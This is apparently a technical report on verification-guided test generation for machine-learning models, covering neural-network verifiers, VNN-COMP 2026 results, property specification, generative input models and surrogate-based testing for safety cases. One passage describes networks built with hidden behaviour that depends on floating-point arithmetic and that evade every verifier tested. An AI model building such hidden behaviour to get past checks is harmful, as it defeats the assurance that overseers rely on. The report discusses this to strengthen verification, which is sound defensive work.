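# Verification-guided test generation for black-box machine learning models, and its use in safety assurance

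## What testing and formal verification can each show about a learned model

Verification-guided test generation is a method for choosing the inputs on which to test a machine-learning model. A program first tries to prove that the model meets a stated requirement for every input in some set. It may succeed, find an input that breaks the requirement, or reach no answer, and the tester uses the pattern of these results to decide which tests to run on the model itself. The method is of most interest when a developer has to convince someone else, such as an aviation authority, that a system is safe, and the model is a black box, meaning that the tester can submit inputs and read outputs but cannot see the structure or the weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

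A learned model is hard to check because nobody wrote its behaviour down. Engineers choose a structure, usually a neural network, and an optimisation procedure adjusts its weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Reviewers learn almost nothing from reading the weights, but they can test the model by running it on chosen inputs, or use formal verification to reason mathematically about a whole set of inputs at once.

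### One network, one property

A well-known small example is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 neural networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to prevent collisions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026), the report on a contest between verification tools, describes each network as having 300 neurons in six layers, with five inputs for the state of the aircraft and five outputs. The system issues the advisory with the lowest output.

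Suppose the requirement is that the network never advises a left turn while the five inputs stay within certain ranges. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, write requirements of this kind as

x ∈ D_in ⟹ f(x) ∈ D_out

where f is the network, D_in is the set of inputs in question (here a five-dimensional box) and D_out is the set of permitted outputs. A requirement in this form is a property.

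A test runs the network on one input and compares the output with what the property permits. The rule for this comparison is called the test oracle. Here the oracle is trivial because it only checks whether the left-turn output is the lowest of the five, and that simplicity is one reason to write properties. By contrast, nobody has a rule that gives the correct label for an arbitrary photograph.

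If a network passes a thousand tests, the tester knows for certain only that it behaves properly at those thousand points. An even grid of about a thousand points over five inputs has only four values per input, since 4⁵ = 1,024. If the tester instead draws the points independently at random, a thousand passes show with 95 per cent confidence that the network fails on less than about 0.3 per cent of the input box, measured by the sampling distribution. They don't show where in the box any failures might lie. All thousand tests would miss a failing region that fills 0.01 per cent of the box about 90 per cent of the time, because 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905.

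A verifier is a program that tries to prove that the property holds at every point of the box. If it succeeds, and the verifier itself is correct, the box contains no failing region of any size, and the result needs no confidence level. The verifier may instead find a counterexample, which is an input that violates the property. The 2026 contest included 186 pairings of an ACAS Xu network with a property, and three verifiers settled all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per pairing, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

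Another entrant, SobolBox, tests the network as a black box. It spreads sample points evenly through the input box and then runs an optimiser from the most promising ones. It found counterexamples for 42 of the 47 violated properties but missed the other five, even though its search is much more sophisticated than a thousand random tests and the networks have only about 13,000 parameters. SobolBox also reported that 115 properties hold, but its documentation describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

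*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if the property holds whenever the verifier returns "true", and as complete if the verifier returns "true" whenever the property holds. (Some tool developers use "complete" for a program that always reaches a verdict given enough time.) Szász and colleagues point out that, by these definitions, a search for counterexamples that returns "true" when it finds none is complete, because it will never find a counterexample where none exists. The search is unsound because it can miss counterexamples that do exist. Testing is a search of this kind, so a passed test suite and a proof are different kinds of evidence, even when both are reported as a "pass".

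### Encoding the model as constraints

A network small enough to work through by hand shows how verifiers construct proofs. It has one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output y. Each hidden neuron applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The first neuron computes h₁ = ReLU(x), the second computes h₂ = ReLU(−x), and the output is y = h₁ + h₂. The network computes the absolute value of x, but a verifier is not given that fact. The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.5.

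One approach hands the question to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a list of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold together. The engineer, or a front-end program, introduces a variable for every neuron and writes down:

- the input range: −1 ≤ x ≤ 1;
- the first neuron: either x ≥ 0 and h₁ = x, or x < 0 and h₁ = 0;
- the second neuron: either −x ≥ 0 and h₂ = −x, or −x < 0 and h₂ = 0;
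- the output: y = h₁ + h₂;
- the opposite of the property: y > 1.5.

The last line makes the constraints describe a counterexample, so the solver searches for a violation of the property. It checks each case of the either/or choices. If x is positive, h₁ equals x and h₂ is zero, so y > 1.5 would require x > 1.5, which is outside the input range. If x is negative, y > 1.5 would require x < −1.5, which is also outside the range. If x is zero, so is y. For any other x, the two neurons cannot both be off, because x would have to be negative and positive at once. Since no case satisfies the constraints, the solver returns "unsatisfiable", or "unsat", which means the property holds for every x in the range. A result of "sat" would mean the solver had found a violation.

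If the threshold is 0.9999 instead of 1.5, the solver finds a solution such as x = 0.99995, which is a genuine counterexample. The violating inputs make up 0.01 per cent of the range, so a thousand uniform random tests would have about a 90 per cent chance of missing them all.

Other verifiers represent each either/or as a variable that must be 0 or 1 and pass the result to a mixed-integer programming solver. In both approaches, every ReLU neuron doubles the number of combinations, so 300 neurons give 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Solvers discard most of these without checking each one, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, a result that Szász and colleagues credit to Katz and colleagues (2017). Roughly, this means that checking a claimed violation is quick, but finding one or ruling one out can be as hard as the classic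 hard problems of logic.

Edoardo Manino built one of the contest's benchmarks by converting random logical formulas with up to 100 yes/no variables into ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. Each network violates its property exactly when some assignment of the variables makes its formula true, so an exact verifier for ReLU networks can also solve any formula of this kind. Four tools nevertheless settled all 100 instances. NP-completeness limits what anyone can promise in advance, but we can infer little from it about whether a particular network can be verified.

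### Propagating bounds through the layers

Bound propagation initially avoids the case analysis by computing a range for each neuron from the ranges in the layer before. In the toy network, both hidden neurons receive a number between −1 and 1. ReLU sets negative values to 0, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. The property requires a sum of at most 1.5. The bound is correct, but it is too loose to prove the property and supplies no counterexample, so the verifier has to return "undecided".

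The bound is loose because it treats the two neurons separately, even though both depend on x and can never both equal 1. Better methods keep track of this shared dependence by bounding each neuron with a straight line in x instead of a constant. For a ReLU whose input z ranges over [−1, 1], the line (z + 1)/2 lies on or above the function across that range. So h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (−x + 1)/2. Adding these bounds cancels the x terms and gives y ≤ 1, which proves the property in a single pass that takes little compute. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, and α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 contest, improves its bounds by optimising choices like this one. Other tools carry more complex shapes from layer to layer. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes NNV, which uses star sets. Each point in a star set is a centre point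 plus a weighted sum of fixed directions, with linear constraints on the weights.

The other remedy is splitting. If the range is cut at x = 0, the second neuron receives no positive input on the right half and is therefore off, so y lies between 0 and 1 there. The left half mirrors the right, and even the crude interval method now succeeds. Repeated splitting with a bound computation on each piece is called branch and bound. The pieces may be parts of the input box or on/off settings of individual neurons. (This report later covers how to use splits of the input box to plan tests.) With no limit on splitting, the method can in principle settle any ReLU network, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

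SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool entered in the 2026 contest, provides a baseline for judging how much splitting helps. It runs a gradient-based search for counterexamples, then computes linear bounds without splitting. It proved 54 of the 139 ACAS Xu properties that hold.

### Why a verifier may return "undecided"

A formal verifier can run out of time before it proves or refutes a property. Konstantin Kaulen ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each property. A robustness property requires a classifier to give the same label to every input within a small distance of a given one. Although all six classifiers had been trained to make such proofs possible, the tool timed out on 2,994 properties, or 5 per cent overall and 14 per cent for the worst network.

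In other cases the verifier finishes but its bounds are too loose to settle the question, as in the toy example. Tumlin and colleagues examined whether a network that recognises handwritten digits keeps its correct answer when the weights in one layer can shift by up to 0.2 per cent of the layer's range, about the rounding error of 8-bit storage. NNV3 proved this for 69 of 100 images, and an older method, Certificated-Robust, proved it for 13. Because both methods over-approximate, the status of the remaining images was unknown in each case. For the same network and question, NNV3 proved the property for at least 56 images that Certificated-Robust had left undecided.

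An undecided verdict depends partly on the verifier and how much time it had. Tools can also stop for reasons such as an unsupported operation or a lack of memory. The verdict is not evidence that the model is right or wrong on the inputs in question, though readers can easily take "no violation found" in a report's summary as weak evidence that it is right.

### What a proof leaves open

A proof covers only the stated property over the stated set of inputs. One of the contest's benchmarks uses a network that classifies sentences, some of them medical queries to a chatbot. Its proposers generated rewordings of each sentence, used a language model to turn them into vectors of numbers, and drew the smallest 30-dimensional box around those vectors. The verifier then proves that a small network classifies every point in the box correctly. A rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the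 box, and the proof does not cover the language model that produces the vectors. Another benchmark concerns the stability of a quadrotor controller. It represents the aircraft's motion with a small neural network trained to approximate the real equations, so the proof holds only for that approximation.

Both main methods also need the model's weights, which appear in every constraint and bound, so a tester with black-box access cannot use either method. Sampling-based methods avoid this requirement but give weaker guarantees. NNV3, for example, includes a mode that needs only outputs and works for any architecture, but its guarantee is probabilistic. The alternative is to verify a surrogate, a second model trained to imitate the one under test, but the tester must then consider how closely the surrogate matches the original.

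The third gap is that proofs usually assume real-number arithmetic, while computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation. Even the order of additions can change the result. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which comes out as 0 in double precision (rounding downwards), while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes out as 1. Manino and colleagues show that a property proved over the real numbers can therefore be false of the code. The SoftSign function, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows in real arithmetic, but it can in 32-bit arithmetic. An input of 15 gives 0.9375, and the slightly larger input 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994.

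Manino and colleagues report, citing earlier work, that errors in the eighth decimal place are large enough to invalidate many of the proofs that network verifiers produce. Szász and colleagues build networks with hidden behaviour that depends on the order or precision of the arithmetic in the machine that runs them. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable to this attack, though the attacker must have knowledge of the target machine. For an honestly trained network, a sensible precaution is to prove the property with some margin, such as y ≤ 1.4 where the requirement is y ≤ 1.5, but a margin does not protect against deliberately hidden behaviour.

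Manino and colleagues tried to verify floating-point neural-network code directly, using eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of code, the largest of which were networks of 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools returned the correct verdict 11 per cent of the time and a wrong one 3 per cent of the time. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) gives an upper bound of PSPACE (problems solvable in a polynomial amount of memory, with no separate limit on time) for floating-point networks, provided that the number format has an exponent of fixed width. PSPACE contains everything in NP and probably much more, so this bound gives little reassurance that verification will be practical. Fixed-point arithmetic, in which the rounding error has a known limit, looks more promising, and Szász and colleagues mention that it permits sound verification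 of the deployed network.

### What the verifiers of 2026 can do

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has run every year since 2020 and is the best public record of what verification tools can do. Its main track in 2026 had 3,373 instances, each with one network, one property to check and a time limit. The table gives the results Ladner and colleagues report for six of the thirteen tools.

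| Tool | Instances settled | Proved | Violated | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 (94%) | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 (92%) | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 (79%) | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 (78%) | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 (46%) | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| SobolBox | 559 (17%) | 204 | 355 | 2 |

SobolBox entered only 11 benchmarks, so its total score somewhat understates its performance. Vibecheck placed second, and its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

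The networks range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, but size is a poor guide to how hard they are to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the largest, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, though some of those properties let only a single pixel vary. The same tool proved 123 of 200 properties for two vision transformers with around 70,000 parameters each, after the proposers had removed the easy cases. No tool proved any property of three traffic-sign networks that use mostly binary weights, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 properties. The type of layer, the training method and the width of the input box all matter at least as much as the parameter count. Manino and colleagues put the practical limit for verification at a few million neurons.

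The 94 per cent figure is not a reliable forecast for other models, because tool teams propose many of the benchmarks and may tune their tools. A benchmark's instances also enter the main track only if at least half of the participants vote for it.

The error column also needs careful reading, because it counts both wrong verdicts and correct ones that lacked a valid counterexample. Agate, which placed thirteenth, has 955 entries in the column, which its developer attributes partly to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Of NeuralSAT's 94 entries, 86 came from the sentence benchmark.

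Errors that go undetected in the contest are more troubling. The organisers generally do not know the right answer in advance, so a wrong "proved" counts as wrong only if somebody produces a counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool named ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. On another image benchmark, CIFAR-100, ACT proved 35 properties and α,β-CROWN 127. Nobody has shown that ACT's 200 answers are wrong, but the perfect score deserves some suspicion. The proposers of the vision transformer benchmark had filtered out nearly every case with a findable counterexample, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound tools.

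Researchers can catch a faulty verifier in two ways. The first is to compare tools. If one returns a counterexample and another reports a proof, running the network on the supposed counterexample shows which tool is wrong, as *DelBugV* (2023) describes. The second is to test verifiers on problems with known counterexamples. *SoundnessBench* (2024) contains 206 instances with counterexamples deliberately trained into the networks and hidden from the usual searches, and it exposed bugs in three established verifiers, including α,β-CROWN. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the model once, but relying on a proof usually means trusting the tool that produced it, which matters when the proof is used as evidence in a safety case.

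Running a model once on a reported counterexample does not always settle whether the counterexample is valid, because rounding can differ between machines. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, found inputs that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. They scored the contest twice, once strictly and once allowing a tolerance of one millionth when checking violations. With the tolerance, more counterexamples counted as valid, so more "proved" answers counted as wrong. SobolBox went from 55 errors to 437 and NNV from none to 19, while α,β-CROWN had none either way. For 2026, the organisers fixed a reference software environment and stopped allowing any tolerance on inputs. A tool still gets full points for finding a violation that holds only within a tolerance of 0.0001 on the output,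 but such a violation no longer counts against a tool that reported a proof.

### Uncertain inputs

Engineers call an input "uncertain" for different reasons, and a test plan that confuses these reasons will misdirect testing.

An input may lie in an undecided region, where the verifier has neither proved the property nor found a counterexample. As the digit example showed, a better verifier can shrink this region even if the model stays the same.

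An input may also lie in what the system safety literature calls the region of uncertainty, the set of situations in which the whole system stays safe if the model is right and becomes unsafe if it is wrong. Two aircraft are outside this region if they are so far apart that any advisory is safe, or so close that no advisory can help. The boundary depends on speeds, turning rates and the other safeguards on board, and an engineer can compute it without examining the network's internals.

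Lastly, the model's outputs may indicate low confidence. In ACAS Xu, the natural sign would be a near-tie between the two lowest outputs. This signal comes from the same training as the advisory, and a model can be wrong even when its outputs indicate high confidence.

Neither the network's margin between advisories nor the verifier's result shows how much safety depends on the advisory. When the aircraft are far apart, the network may score two advisories almost equally and the verifier may run out of time, with no effect on safety. The network may score one advisory well above the others when the aircraft are close, and the verifier may have proved that it never advises a left turn there, but safety still depends on whether the advisory it gives is correct. The proof doesn't establish this because the proved property, like most provable properties, is weaker than correctness.

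### What the tester learns from each verdict

Where the verifier has proved a property, random sampling for violations is largely a waste, because further tests of that property cannot reveal anything new about the mathematical function. Some tests are still worth running on the deployed program to catch rounding and conversion errors. The proof also does not cover properties that nobody wrote down.

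When a verifier reports that a property is violated, it also returns an input as a counterexample. The tester should run this input on the model under test, in the environment where the model will operate, because the violation may be an artefact of rounding or, if the verifier analysed a surrogate, of differences between the surrogate and the model. If the failure is real, the property does not hold and further tests of whether it holds are pointless. The tester should instead find out how far the failure extends around that input and whether the system could encounter such inputs in use.

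Tests are most useful in the region that a verifier leaves undecided. In the earlier example, the failing region fills 0.01 per cent of the input box, and a thousand random tests miss it 90 per cent of the time. Suppose a verifier has proved the property on 95 per cent of the box and left 5 per cent undecided. If its proofs are sound, the failures must lie in that 5 per cent, where they make up 0.2 per cent of the volume. A thousand random tests confined to the undecided region would miss them with a probability of 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 13.5 per cent.

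## Setting the property, the input domain and the access to the model

Engineers must write the property and fix the input domain before a verifier can divide that domain into proved, violated and undecided regions. They make both decisions by judgement, and a proof does not show whether they chose the right property. They also need to know what access to the model they will have, because that determines whether they can prove anything about the model itself.

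### From a hazard to a property

A hazard analysis produces sentences such as "the aircraft turns towards the intruder". To turn such a sentence into a property, the engineer splits it into an assumption about the inputs and an assertion about the outputs. In the ACAS Xu example, the assumption is the set of input ranges and the assertion is the ban on a left turn. Sharma, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *MLCheck*, provide a small language for this, in which the user writes ordinary Python with calls to two functions, Assume and Assert. (Their tool, also named MLCheck, generates tests from the result.)

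Some hazards can't be written as conditions on the model's input. DroNet is a network that takes a drone's camera image and predicts a steering angle and a probability of collision. The hazard might be that the drone swerves on a clear path, but nobody can write "a clear path" as a condition on 40,000 pixels. Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, instead use properties that rely on the network's own estimate. If the predicted probability of collision lies in a given low range, the steering angle must be within a set number of degrees of straight ahead. A tool can check such a property, but a network that predicts a low probability of collision in front of a wall and steers straight into it still satisfies the property.

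### Properties that compare two runs

Often nobody knows the right output for a single input. There is no agreed answer to how large a loan a particular applicant should get, but most people would agree that a higher income should not reduce it. Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, define this requirement in two strengths. Write M for the model, x and x′ for two inputs, and xᵢ for the value of feature i. The model is weakly monotone in feature i if, for all x and x′,

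(xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ and xⱼ = x′ⱼ for every other feature j) ⟹ M(x) ≤ M(x′)

and strongly monotone in feature i if, for all x and x′,

xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ ⟹ M(x) ≤ M(x′)

If a model is strongly monotone in income, its output can depend only on income. When two applicants have the same income, the condition applies in both directions, so each loan must be at least as large as the other. The two loans must therefore be equal, however else the applicants differ. Most writers use "monotonicity" to mean the weak form, which is usually what an engineer wants.

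Individual fairness has a similar structure. Sharma and colleagues call a model individually fair with respect to a sensitive feature s, such as gender, if for all x and x′

(xₛ ≠ x′ₛ and xⱼ = x′ⱼ for every other feature j) ⟹ M(x) = M(x′)

No single run can violate any of these properties. Sharma and Wehrheim give the example of a decision tree that training on the records of five bank customers could produce. The tree reproduces all five decisions, and in the records a longer current contract never goes with a smaller loan. Yet the tree offers a customer with an income of $30,000 a "high" loan if the contract length is 9 and a "medium" loan if it is 10. Either offer could be reasonable by itself, so a test case has to include both inputs to reveal the fault.

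When a property compares two applicants who differ in only one feature, a test generator that draws them independently will almost never produce such a pair, so it has to build the second applicant from the first by changing that feature. A verifier needs a copy of the model's constraints for each applicant. For a network with 300 ReLU neurons, this doubles the either/or choices from 300 to 600 and squares the worst-case number of combinations.

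The idea extends beyond pairs. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "k-safety" for properties that need k runs to check, and presents Nomos, a language for writing them with "requires" and "ensures" statements. One example is a program that lands a simulated spacecraft. Lowering the ground gives the craft more time to land, so it should not crash more often. Because the simulator includes random disturbances, the test plays ten games from each of the two starting states, using the same random seeds for both, so the property covers 20 runs. Across all the case studies, testing found violations in 33 of 52 combinations of model and property, so ordinary training evidently does not ensure these properties by default.

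### Bounding the input domain

The five inputs of ACAS Xu are physical quantities, and an engineer can bound each one from what aircraft can do. The input domain is much harder to define for images. There are 256⁷⁸⁴, or roughly 10¹⁸⁸⁸, possible greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels, and Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2020), in *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers*, put the chance that a random one looks realistic at close to zero. A classifier will still label all of them. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, point out that an animal classifier given a picture of a car returns the name of an animal. They count an input as valid if a human expert can confidently give it one of the labels in the domain.

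The set of all images is a poor input domain because a tool that searches it for counterexamples will usually find one that no camera could produce, and stop there. The test suite then fills with images of coloured noise, and developers spend time on failures that cannot happen in service, while real ones go undetected.

A common alternative is to check robustness around each image in a data set. This local robustness is the most widely studied property, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026). This approach keeps the inputs plausible, but Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024) object in *VeriFlow* that the result then depends on which images the data set contains.

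### Distribution models

Toledo and colleagues proposed a way to search between and beyond the collected images without drifting into noise. They train a generative network on the same kind of data as the model under test. It takes a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, and turns it into an image, and its training aims to make latent vectors drawn from a bell curve produce images like the real ones. They then join the generator G to the front of the network N and restate the property over latent vectors:

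for every z in [−c, c]ᵈ, N(G(z)) ∈ D_out

Here d is the length of the latent vector, and the radius c sets how far from the centre of the bell curve the tool can search. Existing tools can process the combined network as a single model. If they find a z that violates the property, the tester runs the generator on it to get the image.

The main experiment used a small network that classifies pictures of clothing, with 20 properties such as "if the image is classified as a sneaker, sandal scores higher than shirt". Four search tools and three verifiers each ran five times on every property, with and without a generator. To judge whether a counterexample was realistic, Toledo and colleagues passed it through a separate, larger generative model and measured how well that model reconstructed it, on a scale where 1 means identical. The median score was below 0.1 without the generator and above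 0.6 with it. The number of counterexamples changed much less. The search tool DeepFool found 74 without the generator and 56 with it, out of a possible 100, so the classifier violates many of these properties on images that look like clothing.

On DroNet the difference was larger. The study searched only with PGD, because the verifiers could not handle networks of that size. Without a generator, PGD found violations of all ten properties in all five runs, but the images looked like random noise. With a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generator trained by compressing images and rebuilding them, it found violations of six. With a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator is trained to fool a second network that tries to tell real images from generated ones, it found violations of two. Both generators produced images with recognisable features such as roads, trees or horizon lines.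 In total, the study tried 93 distribution models.

The reconstruction score measures how closely an input resembles the training data, as another learned model represents that data. This is a weakness because a deployed camera may record images unlike the training data.

The radius also needs care, because a fixed radius covers less of the distribution as the latent vector gets longer. The 99.99994 per cent coverage that Toledo and colleagues give for a radius of 5 applies to a single latent number. A radius of 3 covers about 99.5 per cent of the distribution for a vector of two numbers, but only about 25 per cent for one of 512, the length they used for DroNet. With one of their clothing generators, raising the radius from 0.25 to 1.25 increased the number of counterexamples from 25 to 95.

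Abu Zaid and colleagues give the engineer more exact control over which images the verifier searches. Their generator is a flow model, which is invertible, so every image has exactly one latent vector. They design it to stretch volume by the same factor everywhere, so the most typical 1 per cent of images, or any other percentage, corresponds exactly to a ball around the centre of the latent space. The engineer can calculate the ball's radius from the latent distribution. With a suitable distribution, linear constraints describe the ball, as many verifiers require. On digit images of 10 × 10 pixels, the verifier Marabou returned noise when it searched all images and recognisable digits when it searched the most typical 1 per cent. Scale is still a problem. As the region grew, Marabou reached the 200-second time limit on a case that a faster, less precise verifier proved in 20 milliseconds.

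Verification contests have since added generators. Kaulen and colleagues describe a 2025 benchmark in which one network generates a camera image of a vehicle at a requested distance and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier has to prove that the two distances stay close while the requested distance and four latent variables vary over small ranges.

A violation in such a combined network may be a failure of the tested model or of the generator. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that someone has to examine the counterexample to determine which. Generator failures are common. Byun and colleagues produced four sets of 1,000 apparent failures on digits and clothing, and human reviewers accepted between 310 and 687 in each set. Their generator for runway images from an aircraft-taxiing task was too unreliable to use in the experiment.

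A test generator can also produce a realistic input whose correct label has changed. Riccio and Tonella had 220 human assessors examine the output of five test generators. One generator, Sinvad, altered photographs of the house number 5 until the classifier changed its answer. Where the assessors agreed about an altered image, they recognised a digit in 90 per cent of cases, but only 9 per cent of these recognisable digits were still a 5. Most of the rest had become a different digit, so the classifier's changed answer was not evidence of an error. Screening for realism would not have caught this, so a tester who assumes that an alteration preserves the label has to check that assumption separately.

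### Choosing a route by access

The tester's access to the model decides which claims are open to proof.

| Access | What the tester can prove | What the tester can only search for |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs only | That a particular input, or pair of inputs, violates the property | Further violations; finding none is not a proof, though random samples support a statistical bound |
| Weights | That the property holds for every input in a stated set | Violations in undecided regions, or in models that the verifier cannot handle |
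| Simulator of the whole system | That a particular starting state leads to an unsafe outcome in the simulator | Other sequences of events in which the model's outputs lead to an accident |

With black-box access, a proof about a surrogate does not carry over to the model under test, as Sharma and Wehrheim acknowledge. The term "black-box" also covers different levels of output detail. Several of the generators that Riccio and Tonella classify as black-box use the model's score for each label to steer the search, so a tester who sees only the final label cannot run them as designed. A distribution model needs no special access, because the tester owns the generator and can submit its images to the model under test.

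Access to the weights makes a proof possible but does not guarantee one, as the DroNet experiment showed. It can also support a quantitative claim. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes a guaranteed range for the probability that the output is safe when the inputs follow a given distribution. The range is valid in service only if that distribution matches the operational profile.

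Assessors often lack the model weights that developers usually have. An assessor who sees only outputs can check the developer's counterexamples but not the proofs, so it is worth negotiating access to the weights before the project depends on proofs.

A simulator is necessary when the hazard develops over time. In the spacecraft example, a small change to the starting state alters every later input, and whether the craft lands cannot be expressed as a property of a single decision. The results hold for the simulator, so their value for the real system depends on how well the simulator matches it.

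### Two specification errors and their symptoms

A property can be so weak that it holds trivially. One cause is an assumption that no input satisfies, for instance because an engineer entered speeds in knots when the model expects feet per second. An implication with a false assumption is true, so a verifier will report a proof, often unusually fast. In testing, the generator will reject every candidate input. The test program that Nomos produces counts these rejections separately from passes, and a run with thousands of rejections and no passes has not tested the property.

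An assumption may be satisfiable even if a tool rejects every input it generates, because the inputs that satisfy it may be rare. Sharma and colleagues ran the testing tool Hypothesis on a property that applies only to images containing a fixed pattern of pixels. It typically stopped after about 40 minutes with the message "Unable to satisfy assumptions". They suspect that 100 input features were too many for the tool, but the pattern alone could explain the failure. Images with the pattern exist, but if seven pixels with 256 levels each must match, a uniform random draw succeeds about once in 7 × 10¹⁶ attempts. A solver can distinguish a rarely satisfied assumption from an unsatisfiable one by searching for one input that meets the assumption, with the assertion left out.

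The assertion can also be too weak. For example, a model that refuses every loan is both monotone and fair. The engineer can detect this weakness with little effort by checking the property on a deliberately useless model like this one. If the useless model passes, the engineer needs further properties before a proof has much bearing on the hazard.

The opposite mistake is a domain that leaves out hazardous cases. A sign of it is that failures disappear, or proofs start to succeed, when only the domain model has changed. In the clothing experiment, the verifiers proved no problems until a generator was placed in front of the network, after which one of them, nnenum, proved 25. That generator had a latent vector of two numbers and a single hidden layer of 24 neurons, chosen so that every verifier could process it, and it can represent only a small fraction of the possible pictures of clothing.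 Toledo and colleagues call for further work to ensure that the generator is faithful before anyone relies on such proofs. The fall from six violated DroNet properties to two may have a similar explanation, since GANs tend to produce sharp images but miss parts of the distribution.

Automatic filters for realism can also reject valid inputs. When one test generator redrew house numbers in black and white, the two filters that Riccio and Tonella tried rejected all but one of the 100 images. Human assessors agreed on 76 of the images and recognised a house number in 46. Images taken at night or in fog also differ from most of the training set, and the hazard may arise in those conditions.

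The engineer can check for omissions by collecting images of the hazardous situations, from incident records or staged trials, and testing whether the generator can reproduce them within the chosen radius. With a flow model this takes one calculation per image, because inverting the model gives the latent vector directly. Any case that falls outside the radius needs a wider radius, a retrained generator or its own tests. For those tests, the engineer can add conditions such as rain or fog to ordinary images.

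## Generating tests when only the model's inputs and outputs are visible

A verifier needs a model's weights or rules, which a tester with black-box access can't see. In Sharma and Wehrheim's method, verification-based testing, the tester trains a surrogate on the model's answers and uses a solver to find counterexamples for the surrogate. The tester then tries these on the real model and reports only those that are counterexamples for it too. A poor surrogate can therefore waste time and cause the tester to miss faults, but it can't cause a false alarm.

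Software engineers used learning-based testing, in which they learn a model of a program in order to test it, well before anyone tried it on machine learning. *Beyond Pass/Fail* (2025), a survey of the method, lists a vehicle-platooning simulator, control units from the truck maker Scania and a set of Android apps among the systems tested earlier.

### The procedure

For monotonicity, the steps are:

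1. Draw random inputs, add some rows of the training data, and record the model's answer to each. (In the experiments, 90 per cent were random.)
2. Train a decision tree on these answers.
3. Translate the tree into constraints, with one copy for each input of the pair, add the opposite of the property, and pass everything to the SMT solver Z3.
4. If Z3 returns "unsatisfiable", stop without a violation.
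5. Otherwise take the pair that Z3 returns and ask for variations on it.
6. Run each candidate pair on the model under test. If the model violates the property, report the pair and stop.
7. If no candidate succeeds, add the inputs on which the tree and the model disagreed to the training set, with the model's answers, and return to step 2. Give up after a fixed number of candidates, 1,000 in the experiments.

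When a candidate fails, the tree's outputs violate the property on that pair of inputs but the model's do not, so the tree and the model must disagree on at least one of the two inputs. Each failure therefore corrects the tree at a point where its error affects the property, which more random training data would do only by chance.

### The loan example as a solver query

The loan tree from the monotonicity example has four rules, with income in thousands of dollars:

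- contract below 10 and income below 30: "no";
- contract below 10 and income 30 or more: "high";
- contract 10 or more and income below 50: "medium";
- contract 10 or more and income 50 or more: "high".

Z3 receives these rules twice, once for each applicant, with the offers coded as no = 0, medium = 1 and high = 2. The negated property is

contract₁ ≤ contract₂, income₁ = income₂, class₁ > class₂

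Each of the two applicants falls under one of four rules, which makes 16 combinations. In the only combination that satisfies the constraints, the first applicant falls under the second rule, the second applicant falls under the third, and their shared income is at least 30 and below 50. Z3 returns an income of 30 and contract lengths of 9 and 10, for which the offer drops from "high" to "medium".

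Sharma and Wehrheim describe the query as a test of income, but the code in their figure tests contract length. A query about income would have returned "unsatisfiable" because this tree is weakly monotone in income. At any fixed contract length, raising the income moves the offer from "no" to "high" or from "medium" to "high".

So far, the fault has been found only in the tree. If the model under test offers "medium" to both applicants, the candidate is false, and the method adds the input with income 30 and contract length 9 to the training set with the label "medium". Training the next tree on this example may move the boundary that produced the false candidate.

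### Varying the counterexamples

Training a new tree after every failed pair would be slow, so the method first collects a batch of candidates from the current tree. It does this in two ways, which Sharma and Wehrheim call pruning because each rules out part of the solver's search space.

Pruning data instances takes the values in the counterexample one at a time and uses Z3 to find another solution in which that value is different. For example, ruling out a contract length of 9 gives 8, and then ruling out 8 gives 7. This produces many pairs quickly, but they tend to come from the same few branches of the tree.

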